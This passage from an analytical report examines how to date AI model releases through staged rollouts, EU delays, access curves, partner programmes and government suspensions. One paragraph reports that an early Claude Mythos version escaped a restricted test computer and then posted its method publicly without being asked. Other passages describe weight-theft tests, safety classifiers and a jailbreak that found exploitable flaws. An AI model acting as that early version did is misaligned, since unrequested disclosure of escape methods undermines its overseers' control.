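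Splits of this kind last longer when the missing feature is an ability of the model itself. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 as a single model that could take in and produce text, sound and images. The "o" stood for "omni". Its abilities reached the public separately:

- People could use it for text, and show it images, from 13 May.
- A small group of Plus subscribers got its new voice mode on 30 July, 78 days later.
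- Plus subscribers in most countries got the voice mode from 24 September, day 134, and those in the EU on 22 October, day 162.
- Image generation arrived in ChatGPT on 25 March 2025, day 316.

All of these were called GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024, it showed examples of images the model had generated natively, but the public couldn't use this feature until more than ten months later. Until then, ChatGPT made images by passing a description to a separate model, DALL·E 3. The two looked similar to users, who could have been mistaken about which one they had.

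Limited capacity also delayed part of the image generator's release. OpenAI had meant to include free users from the start, but demand was so high that it limited access to paying customers for several days, until it could cope.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times between May 2024 and March 2025, so the version that generated images in March was probably not the May 2024 model with a feature switched on. An outsider can't tell how much of the 316 days went on further training, safety work or waiting for capacity. The figure is a sound measure of how long the public waited for the ability after seeing it, but a poor measure of how long OpenAI's staff had a finished image generator to themselves.

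Astra's rollout followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. OpenAI made it available to ChatGPT's voice mode on 9 September, five days after Plus subscribers got it in Work. On 29 September it added "dots", agents that run on Astra and keep working between conversations, and a faster way of running Astra, for which Pro subscribers needed a new $500 plan. For most purposes, a catalogue would do better to record these as features of a model that was already out than as separate releases, because customers could already buy access to the underlying abilities. The exception is a feature that lets users do something they could not do before, as GPT-4o's voice and pictures did.

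### Country

The public access date requires access in only one country, so it ignores everyone outside that country. The best-known delays concern the European Union:

| Product | Open to the public elsewhere | Open in the EU | EU delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 10 May 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 64 days |
| Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot | 11 July 2023 | mid-May 2024 | about 10 months |
| Meta AI, Meta's assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | about 18 months |
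| GPT-4o's voice mode | 24 September 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 28 days |
| Sora | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 days |
| Computer History, a ChatGPT feature | 13 August 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 7 days |

For someone in France, Sora came out 379 days after its announcement, not 298. The ten-month delay for Claude.ai in Europe applies only to the chatbot. Anthropic had opened its API to European developers earlier in 2024, so for part of those ten months Europeans could use Claude through another company's product or by writing a program, but not on Anthropic's own website.

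Computer History, a recent case, is a feature rather than a model. It lets ChatGPT refer to what a person has been doing in other apps on a Mac. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) listed it in August 2026 as unavailable in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Pro users there got it a week later. OpenAI's dots are closer to a model launch because they run on Astra. OpenAI excluded Pro users in the same countries when it introduced dots on 29 September, and its release notes had recorded no change by 30 October, 31 days later.

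Companies commonly delay a launch in a particular country because they are unsure about the law, are short of computing capacity, or have a model that does not yet work well in the local language. They often don't say which, but the pattern of excluded countries helps to tell these reasons apart.

When Google opened Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023, people in London could use it but people in Dublin could not. The likely reason is the law, since Ireland is in the EU. Most people in Ireland speak English, and Google could presumably have found the capacity for five million more people. There is also direct evidence that the law mattered. Google had intended to open Bard in the EU in June, but the Irish Data Protection Commission, the lead regulator for Google's use of personal data in the EU, objected that the company had not given it enough information. Google postponed the launch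 until July.

Without English-speaking Ireland, we could not tell from the dates whether language or location had kept Bard out of the EU, because Google opened Bard there on the same day it added support for more than 40 languages, including German. Canada is harder to explain. Most Canadians speak English and EU law does not apply there, but Canada was also missing from the list in May 2023, and Canadians had to wait until February 2024.

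OpenAI's exclusion lists also follow legal borders. When it held back GPT-4o's voice mode in some countries in September 2024, it left out Liechtenstein, which has about 40,000 inhabitants. Excluding so few people would save almost no computing capacity. The most likely reason is that Liechtenstein applies the EU's data protection law through the European Economic Area. For dots, OpenAI applied the exclusion to personal Pro accounts but not to Business Premium. That fits a concern about consumers' personal data better than a shortage of capacity, though OpenAI gave no reason.

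Meta openly blamed Europe's complex regulations. The dispute was partly about training, and in June 2024 Meta postponed Meta AI's European launch after the Irish regulator asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. When Meta AI arrived, it offered only text chat at first. Meta's explanation may well be true, but it deserves some caution, because a company lobbying against rules gains from pointing to products those rules have delayed.

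A company that is short of processors usually rations access by queue, price or message limit, as OpenAI did with Astra and GPT-4o's images, because these methods let it favour the customers who pay most. Blocking whole countries is a poor way to save computing power because it also shuts out people there who are on expensive plans.

Where the computing happens can matter even if nobody is excluded by location, because some organisations must keep their data within a particular region. When OpenAI added the faster mode for Astra to its API on 29 September, it offered processing in the United States but not in the EU. A German hospital that had to keep patient records in Europe could have bought the service but not used it. Nine days later, OpenAI's changelog listed the same mode with EU data residency for a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

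Countries whose governments must approve a model before launch are a separate matter, because there the company may be ready and willing.

There seems to be no systematic count of EU launch delays. The table collects cases that people noticed, so averaging them would not give the typical delay. It misses simultaneous launches, which attract no headlines. GPT-4o's text arrived in Europe with no special wait, and OpenAI began its October rollout of GPT-6 "globally". A proper count would start from a list of all launches by the main developers, fixed in advance, and record a delay of zero for each one that reached the EU on the first day. It would also include unresolved cases such as dots. The delays in the table range from a week to a year and a half with no steady trend, so they give little support to a claim that the problem is getting worse or going away.

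### The access curve

A single date loses most of this information. A fuller description would give, for every day after launch, the share of potential users who can use the model:

**A(*t*) = U(*t*) / N**

Here U(*t*) is the number of people who have access on day *t*, and N is the number of potential users. The access curve plots A against time. It stays flat while nothing changes, rises gradually as people are admitted from a waitlist, jumps when a company opens access to a whole plan or country, and falls if a company takes access away.

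Each release date is then the first day on which A(*t*) reaches a chosen threshold. The 1% date is when it reaches 0.01, and the 50% date is when it reaches 0.5, meaning that half of all potential users have access to the model.

Suppose that a company with 100 million users launches an invented model called Kestrel:

| Day | Step | People with access by the end of the day | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
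| 0 | Chosen partners | 20,000 | 0.02% |
| 10 | A waitlist opens and admits 100,000 people a day | 120,000 | 0.12% |
| 19 | The waitlist continues | 1,020,000 | 1.02% |
| 40 | All paid plans outside the EU | 10 million | 10% |
| 60 | Free users outside the EU | 85 million | 85% |
| 100 | Everyone in the EU | 100 million | 100% |

Kestrel's 1% date is day 19 and its 50% date is day 60. On its public access date, day 40, a tenth of users have the model. If the company had admitted people from the waitlist ten times as fast, the 1% date would have been day 10 and the 50% date would not have changed. The EU delay affects neither date and would show up only in a 90% date, day 100.

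For Astra, OpenAI has published one of the numbers needed. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts weekly users at 1.2 billion. If those are the potential users, 1% is 12 million people and 50% is 600 million. OpenAI almost certainly has more than 12 million paying subscribers, so Astra probably reached 1% on 4 September or very soon after, allowing for accounts that received the model late and Enterprise administrators who had not switched it on. It had not reached 50% by 30 October, since free users still had no access and it is implausible that half of ChatGPT's users pay.

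The estimate counts people as able to use Astra only if their existing account includes it. But a free user willing to spend $20 could have had it on 4 September, and the definition of public access treats that person as having access. By that definition, the curve rises to nearly 100% on the second day, at least in countries where OpenAI sells subscriptions. This second curve shows when a determined person could get the model, including one who meant to misuse it. The first is a better guide to how many people had the model readily available, and so to when its effects on work or education might begin.

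N is also open to argument. It could be a company's current customers, all adults with an internet connection, or everyone in a particular profession. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so a curve based on all the world's internet users would level off well below 100% however widely the model was released elsewhere. A developer could also make its launch look faster by counting only a small group, such as subscribers. A published 50% date would mean little unless the company also stated which population it counted.

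U(*t*) also doesn't account for weekly limits. A Pro subscriber with 50 messages a week in Chat and a developer who can pay for millions of requests through the API each add one person to it. A curve of actual use, such as Astra's share of all the text that OpenAI's models produce each day, would show the difference. But that curve would reflect demand as well as access, so a model that nobody liked would never appear to have come out.

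Companies do not publish access curves, but they must hold much of the data. OpenAI could not have given subscribers one reset for each day they went without Astra unless it knew which accounts had the model on which day. Companies probably keep the data private for commercial reasons. Competitors could work out how many people subscribe to each plan from the steps in a curve, and could get some idea of a company's spare computing capacity from the slope of its waitlist. A published curve would also look awkward beside a launch notice announcing the model "today". There has also been little demand for the figures, since journalists and databases usually use a single date.

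Outsiders can only put limits on the curve. Release notes show when a plan or country became eligible, and forum posts show that some accounts got access later, but neither shows how many people had access and how many were still waiting. A company that wanted to protect its customer numbers could publish just the dates when 1% and 50% of potential users had access, along with its definition of a potential user. For Astra, those dates would have shown whether most subscribers waited hours or several days during the "messy" rollout.

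## Does access for chosen partners count as release?

Giving a model to chosen partners releases it to them but not to the public, so a record should give a separate date for each release. Claude Mythos Preview has only a partner release date. About 50 organisations that Anthropic had chosen could use the model by 7 April 2026. Nobody else could buy it, and Anthropic had no plan to make it generally available.

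Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview uses "release" in both senses. Anthropic wrote that it "decided to release the model to a small number of partners", but wrote in a footnote about a changed heading that "the model has not been released".

Readers also disagreed about whether the model had been released. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called the model the first since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. That overstates the case, because DeepMind had announced Gopher without offering it to anyone. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* wrote that the model was "sort of released today, if you count the system card".

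The commenter then used that date to calculate a doubling time. Anthropic had released its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, 61 days earlier, and another participant had estimated that Mythos Preview could handle tasks 5.7 times as long. That implies a doubling every 61 / log₂(5.7) ≈ 24 days. If the release date is instead 9 June, when Anthropic first sold a comparable model to the public, the gap is 124 days and the doubling time is about 49 days. The 5.7 figure was a rough extrapolation from a nearly saturated programming benchmark, and the participant who made it distrusted it. But even with a perfect estimate of the improvement, using the later date would have roughly doubled the result.

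### How Mythos Preview reached its partners

| Date, 2026 | What happened | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Just before 24 February | Anthropic reviewed an early version for 24 hours | A small testing group on its staff |
| 24 February | Anthropic opened that version for internal use | Staff |
| Undated | Anthropic shared early versions outside the company | "Some external pilot users" |
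| March | METR tested an early version | METR's evaluators |
| 7 April | Anthropic published the system card and announced Project Glasswing | About 50 partner organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic announced an expansion of Glasswing | About 150 more organisations, once each met its security requirements |
| 9 June | Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: everyone who already had Mythos Preview |

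The review before 24 February was new. Anthropic had let staff use versions of earlier models as soon as checks during training suggested they were ready. This time it first kept the model out of tools that let it act on the company's own systems, such as its programming agent, Claude Code. Reviewers ran about a dozen kinds of test in parallel. In one, they replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, and in another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and research leaders then allowed the model into those tools.

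A small group had the model during the review, so the first employee used it at least a day before 24 February. That makes little difference to a wait of weeks, and the differences between versions matter more. Anthropic changed the model's training several times after staff began using it, partly because of what they saw. In one test, researchers told an early version to break out of a restricted computer and contact the person running the test. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic did not see misbehaviour that severe in the final version.

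Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes an early internal checkpoint, a saved state of the model during training, from the "much stronger" final version that went to partners in April. Staff had a model called Mythos Preview 42 days before Anthropic announced the partners' access, but they can't have had the partners' version for all that time.

Anthropic gave no names or dates for the external pilot users, and partners already had access when Anthropic announced it on 7 April. The safest entry for the partner access date is therefore "no later than 7 April".

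### What the Glasswing partners got

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives defenders early use of its strongest models so they can repair important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access. Google competes directly with Anthropic, so at least one rival could use the model two months before the public could buy anything similar.

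Partners used Mythos Preview to scan their own code for vulnerabilities, write patches and check new software before shipping it. They had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June, when Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The expansion extended the project to operators and suppliers from industries such as power, water and healthcare, in more than 15 countries. CTV News reported the new total in *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*. The new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so for them 2 June was only an announcement date.

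The list price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, where tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. A job that read two million tokens of code and wrote 200,000 would cost $75. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover this use, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 partners if split equally. Many of them may have paid little or nothing at first.

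Anthropic's terms limited the partners to defensive cybersecurity, although Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model and the company's best at programming in general. A bank in the programme could use the model to search its payment software for security flaws but not to analyse investments. Within security work, partners had more freedom than ordinary customers usually get. Anthropic monitored their requests for misuse but did not block the ones its detectors flagged, because a defender may need to write an attack to prove that a flaw is real.

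So even the partners had only partial access to the model. As far as Anthropic has disclosed, no customers, except possibly the pilot users, could use a model this strong for ordinary work until June.

### Evaluators and customers

METR had Mythos Preview before most of the partners did, but to evaluate the model rather than put it to work as the partners did. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version during a limited window in March. METR estimated that this version had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

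According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators get such a figure by connecting the model to software that gives it tools, then running it six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in all. People check the suspicious successes for cheating. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks and produces a measurement, whereas a Glasswing partner uses the model to repair software.

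Evaluators' access should not count as release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR their most capable internal models to study between 16 February and 16 March 2026. If that counted as release, all four companies would have released those models by mid-March, including any that customers could not use. Any of the four could also have withdrawn from the study without the public hearing about it.

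Partner access can reasonably be counted as release if outsiders may use the model for their own purposes and keep the benefit. OpenAI invited safety researchers to try o3 in December 2024, but its terms allowed only safety research, so their access was not a release by this test. Glasswing partners' access was, even though Anthropic called the programme a "research preview" and planned to share what it learned from them.

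Some early users fall between testers and customers. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic let some customers run their own tests. The payments company Stripe reported that the model had completed a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team over two months by hand. Stripe was already using the model as a customer if it kept the new code, but was only testing it if it threw the code away. In unclear cases like this, a record should give the date of access and what the outsider was allowed to do. Anthropic did not publish a date for Stripe's access.

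METR's policy is to publish an estimate it can stand behind "once a model is public". It added "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" to its results on 8 May, when only selected organisations could use the model. METR may have considered the model public because people knew it existed.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic launched one new model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 has extra safeguards and was open to everyone. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5 and limited it to Glasswing partners, with selected biology researchers to follow. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the $75 job would now cost $30.

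Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests in risky areas. For cybersecurity they work in two stages:

1. A probe reads the model's internal activity and screens all traffic.
2. If the probe flags something, a second language model examines the conversation, and the two verdicts together decide whether to block it.

In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Through the API, the request fails by default, with a reason attached. Developers can write code to send the request to another model or ask Anthropic to do so automatically.

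The classifiers also cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy Fable by distillation, and work on building frontier language models. Two days after launch, Anthropic changed the last category so that Opus handled those requests too. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic sent most requests to Opus, including harmless ones, because it wanted to launch quickly.

Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback. That average covers people with very different jobs. Someone drafting contracts might never be switched to Opus 4.8, while a biologist would be using it for most of a working day. On Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

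Access to Fable also varied by plan. It was fully available on the API and on business plans that charge by use. Anthropic included it at no extra cost in the Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise subscriptions for two weeks, through 22 June, and said it would extend that period if it could. After that, subscribers would have to buy usage credits to use Fable until Anthropic had enough computing capacity to put it back in the plans.

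This schedule doesn't affect Fable's public access date, which is 9 June. Anyone could buy access that day, and pay-per-use access after 23 June would still have been public. (The government-ordered suspension of both models came later.) But a subscriber who was away for the second half of June could reasonably say that Fable had been available and then no longer was.

### Did Fable 5 end the wait for Mythos Preview?

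When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it said it hoped to eventually offer models of that level to all its users, once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it said the safeguards were ready. It described Fable as a "Mythos-class" model and told Glasswing partners that the new model, in its Mythos 5 form, would be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases.

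Test results support that description. METR tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model generally beat the early Mythos Preview. In an Anthropic test of how much a model could speed up the training of a small language model, Mythos 5 achieved a speedup of about 70 times, compared with 61 for Mythos Preview and 33 for Opus 4.8. Both tests used the model without Fable's classifiers, and Fable might have handed some of the training work to Opus. For most ordinary programming, though, the public very likely got at least the abilities Anthropic had withheld in April.

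The case against is that Fable is a different model and lacks the ability that caused the wait. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and in that area Fable gave the public nothing beyond Opus 4.8, which they already had. A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed to offer Mythos-level abilities generally. It was most likely hoping for safeguards precise enough to stop attackers while letting defenders through, whereas Fable's classifiers block both.

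The answer therefore depends on the work somebody wanted to do:

| Kind of work | Glasswing partners from April | The public from 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and testing software flaws | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8, by fallback |
| Ordinary programming, writing and analysis | Outside the terms for Mythos Preview | Fable 5 |
| Biology and chemistry | Outside the terms for Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 for most requests |

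Partners and the public both gained access for ordinary work on 9 June. Partners had already gained access for security work in April, but no one else did in June. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the successor as available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, so Anthropic was still choosing who could use the less restricted version.

Mythos Preview should stay in the records as "partner access by 7 April 2026, no public access", with a note that Mythos 5 replaced it. Giving it Fable's date would produce a lag of 105 days, but that lag would run from the first internal use of one model to the launch of another. OpenAI changed the model but kept the o3 name, whereas Anthropic changed both the model and the name but kept roughly the same level of ability. A researcher can therefore use 9 June as the date the public got access to that level of ability, provided the claim leaves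 out cybersecurity and biology.

### Trusted access at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Glasswing began with organisations that Anthropic had picked. In June the company planned to add a trusted access programme that cybersecurity organisations could apply to join. It planned another for biology, in which a few researchers would get Fable with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones still in place. Two users with "trusted access" to the same model may therefore have different abilities available to them.

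OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme for cyber defenders, which has offered GPT-5.5-Cyber. The public could already use the ordinary GPT-5.5, so the restriction covered only a specialised version. Google's pilot of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber also seems, from the name, to have involved a security version of a more general model. In cases like these, the date defenders got the Cyber version should be kept separate from the date the public got the ordinary one.

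A Cyber version is better listed as a separate model if the developer trained it further for security work. If the developer only relaxed the safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, the two versions are one model with two access dates.

OpenAI gave defenders access to GPT-6 Astra only about a day before other users, so counting partner access as release would barely change its release date. Mythos Preview has a release date only if partner access counts as release.

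A competitor's public model can also shorten the wait for people who were left out of a preview. On Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. People outside Glasswing could therefore get some of the advantage from OpenAI. Some commentators thought the two models were about equal. Epoch AI attributes this partly to confusion between the early and April versions of Mythos Preview.

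As these programmes grow, the word "partner" fits their members less well. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Even at that size, access would not be public by the definition used here if the company still decided whom to admit. But an identity check that everyone with a valid document passes is more like an age limit than a selection, and there would be a good case for giving a public access date to a programme with no other requirement.

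### Where does internal use end?

Researchers disagree about whether a deployment is still internal once outsiders have access. The strictest definitions, such as that of Stix and colleagues, require that only the developer have access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also requires this, and defines external deployment as making a system available to customers or the public. METR's test of Mythos Preview in March falls between internal and external deployment, because the model was no longer exclusive to Anthropic, but METR was neither a customer nor the general public.

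Other definitions deal with that gap differently. Pistillo collects several in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. Meta's is exclusive, covering only models available to its own personnel. Acharya and Delaney also count as internal a model that the company has opened to "a few external experts". The International AI Safety Report puts private customers on the external side, along with the public. Applied to Mythos Preview, the definitions give these answers:

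| Internal deployment means | When it ended for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Access for the developer alone | When the first outsider got in, no later than March |
| Access for staff and perhaps a few outside experts | By 7 April, when about 50 organisations had it |
| Anything short of deployment to private customers or the public | By 7 April, or earlier if the pilot users were customers |
| Use for privileged tasks inside the developer | Only when staff stopped using it for such work |

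In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock and colleagues propose the task-based definition in the last row. They argue that outsiders need to know how much freedom a company gives a model that does such work, and how it monitors the model, even if no one else has access.

Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, on average, as they were without AI. The 24-hour review missed the model's most worrying behaviour, which came to light later during internal use. Giving partners such as Cisco or Apple access to the model would not have removed either concern.

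Kwon and Casper's own description of how companies use their models also supports this. Staff may be able to change a model's instructions or let it edit experimental code or start training runs, none of which an outside customer can do. Staff can use a public model in all these ways too. Under an exclusive definition, this use would stop counting on launch day, even though it had not changed.

Charnock and colleagues still consider exclusivity important, suggesting the term "unreleased models" for those available exclusively or almost exclusively to the developer, because such models pose distinct dangers. Outsiders find it especially hard to judge what an unreleased model can do, and so how much harm a thief could cause with it. "Almost exclusively" allows for access by evaluators like METR. It is less clear whether the phrase also allows for access by 50 organisations, including several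 of the world's largest technology companies, though Charnock and colleagues do call Mythos "unreleased".

Their task-based definition is better for deciding which models a company should report on. It works poorly for measuring a release lag, because that kind of use may continue for years after a launch and so gives no end date. The lag is better measured to the day the first customers gained access, with the date evaluators gained access noted separately. Anthropic could make the figure for Mythos Preview more exact by publishing when its external pilot users started and whether they used the model for their own work.

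## What happens to the date when a government controls access or a model is withdrawn?

A government can delay public access to a model or end access that has already begun. A delay makes the release lag a poor measure of how long the developer would have waited on its own. A model that is withdrawn and later restored has two release dates, the day people first got access and the day they got it permanently.

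### Ernie Bot

Baidu, the Chinese search company, showed its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and let invited users try it. It opened the chatbot to the public on 31 August, 168 days later, after the government approved it. TRT World's *China's Baidu rolls out its ChatGPT rival ERNIE Bot to public* (2023) listed Baichuan and Zhipu AI as also having approval, and Fortune (2023) included ByteDance in the first group approved. Ernie Bot wasn't available outside China, according to Banglanews24, but its public access date is still 31 August.

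Baidu spent less than the full 168 days waiting for a decision. China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August, day 152, and the chatbot opened to the public 16 days later. For most of the wait, the government was still writing the rules Baidu would have to meet. Baidu could also keep improving the chatbot during that time, and might have held it back for a while even without a regulator.

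Those rules still form the basis of Chinese approval. Before offering the public a chatbot or similar service, a company must assess the service's security, including whether its answers comply with content rules. DW's *China* reported that apps must "adhere to the core values of socialism" and avoid threatening national security. The company then files its assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes a list of accepted services. An app built on a model already on the list needs only a simpler local registration. By the end of 2024, the list had 302 entries.

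The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company's own staff can use a model before it is approved. Any delay in approval therefore lengthens the time between internal use and public access.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before launch, its first such request to any developer, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, wanted OpenAI to start with a small group of partners while the administration worked out how to test new models. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

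OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June, offering the flagship, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, through the API and Codex. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that about 20 customers had approval at that point and that OpenAI named none of them. The headline of Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) suggests that all were in the United States.

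The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, then examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) reports that Sol was available from that day in ChatGPT on the Plus plan and above, in Codex and through the API. Sol's public access date is therefore 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

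Some outsiders evidently had GPT-5.6 well before the announced preview began on 26 June, but OpenAI has not said when partners first got access. In Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent*, Pietro Schirano, chief executive of the software company MagicPath, said he had been testing the model "for months". Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, described going without it "when we lost access", so at least one outsider lost the model before the public launch. Browne didn't say why, but the government's request is a plausible reason, since someone with early access would not automatically have been on the new list.

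### Who decided when Sol came out?

OpenAI described the arrangement in milder terms to the public than to its staff. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that it was starting small at the government's request and had told officials about the partners' participation. It added that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) gives a version in between, in which OpenAI put forward names and the government gave feedback.

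When a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light" for the wider launch, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted". The official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and pointed to Trump's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing. After the launch, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth". Quartz reported that the exchange involved the Commerce Secretary, the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director, and that federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve.

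Critics with quite different politics called this de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the executive order created a preapproval regime that was involuntary in practice. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was repurposing existing powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and that the treatment of Fable 5 implicitly threatened every later model.

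The White House has the stronger legal argument, since nobody has pointed to a rule that required OpenAI to wait. The critics are more convincing about what happened in practice. OpenAI changed its planned launch because officials asked, and said publicly that it disliked the result. It agreed two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's best model off the market. A company in that position could refuse, but it couldn't estimate the risk of doing so, because there were no published criteria and no way to appeal.

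A record can list the dates without any claim about whether the government approved the release. "Limited preview at the government's request, 26 June; public access, 9 July" is accurate by everyone's account, whereas "approved by the government, 9 July" is disputed.

### Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the government intervened.

| Date, 2026 (US Eastern time) | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 |
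|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched it | The public |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic received the government's directive | The public, for a few more hours |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Anthropic cut off access | No customers |
| 26 June | The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back | No customers |
| 30 June | The government lifted its controls | No customers |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access on its own platforms | The public |

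The directive was an export control, a type of order that normally stops companies from sending sensitive technology abroad. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

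Willison ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute, so the end of access can be dated to the minute. The script got a reply just before 9:58 pm and an error at 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after Anthropic received the directive. Quartz (2026) had reported roughly 90 minutes' notice, so either the deadline was later than that or Anthropic missed it.

The stated reason was national security. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report from researchers at Amazon. The researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

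Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and reported that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. If that is right, attackers could still get the same abilities from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

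Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but outside experts reached it too. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. Officials may have had evidence that Stamos couldn't see, but they have not published any. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objected that the government can suspend a company's main product with little warning and under criteria the public has never seen.

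Anthropic had some private warning. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the model was slightly less useful to programmers when it returned, although its weights had not changed.

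Anthropic could not immediately restore Fable 5 on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so companies that bought the model through one of them had to wait until after 1 July.

### First release and lasting release

Fable 5 needs two release dates, 9 June for its first release and 1 July for the start of lasting public access. It was unavailable for 19 of the 22 days between them. Bove rounded the interruption to two weeks, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* rounded it to three.

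Any hosted model can be withdrawn at any time, so "lasting" needs a definition. A workable rule is to use the first day of the first unbroken stretch of public access that lasts at least 30 days. Sora's lasting date is then the same as its first date, 9 December 2024, with a separate entry for the day it closed. If the rule instead required a model to be available today, Sora would have no lasting date, although OpenAI sold it for about 500 days. Fable 5's June stretch is too short, so its lasting date is 1 July. The choice of 30 days is arbitrary, but any minimum from four days to four weeks would give the same date for Fable 5.

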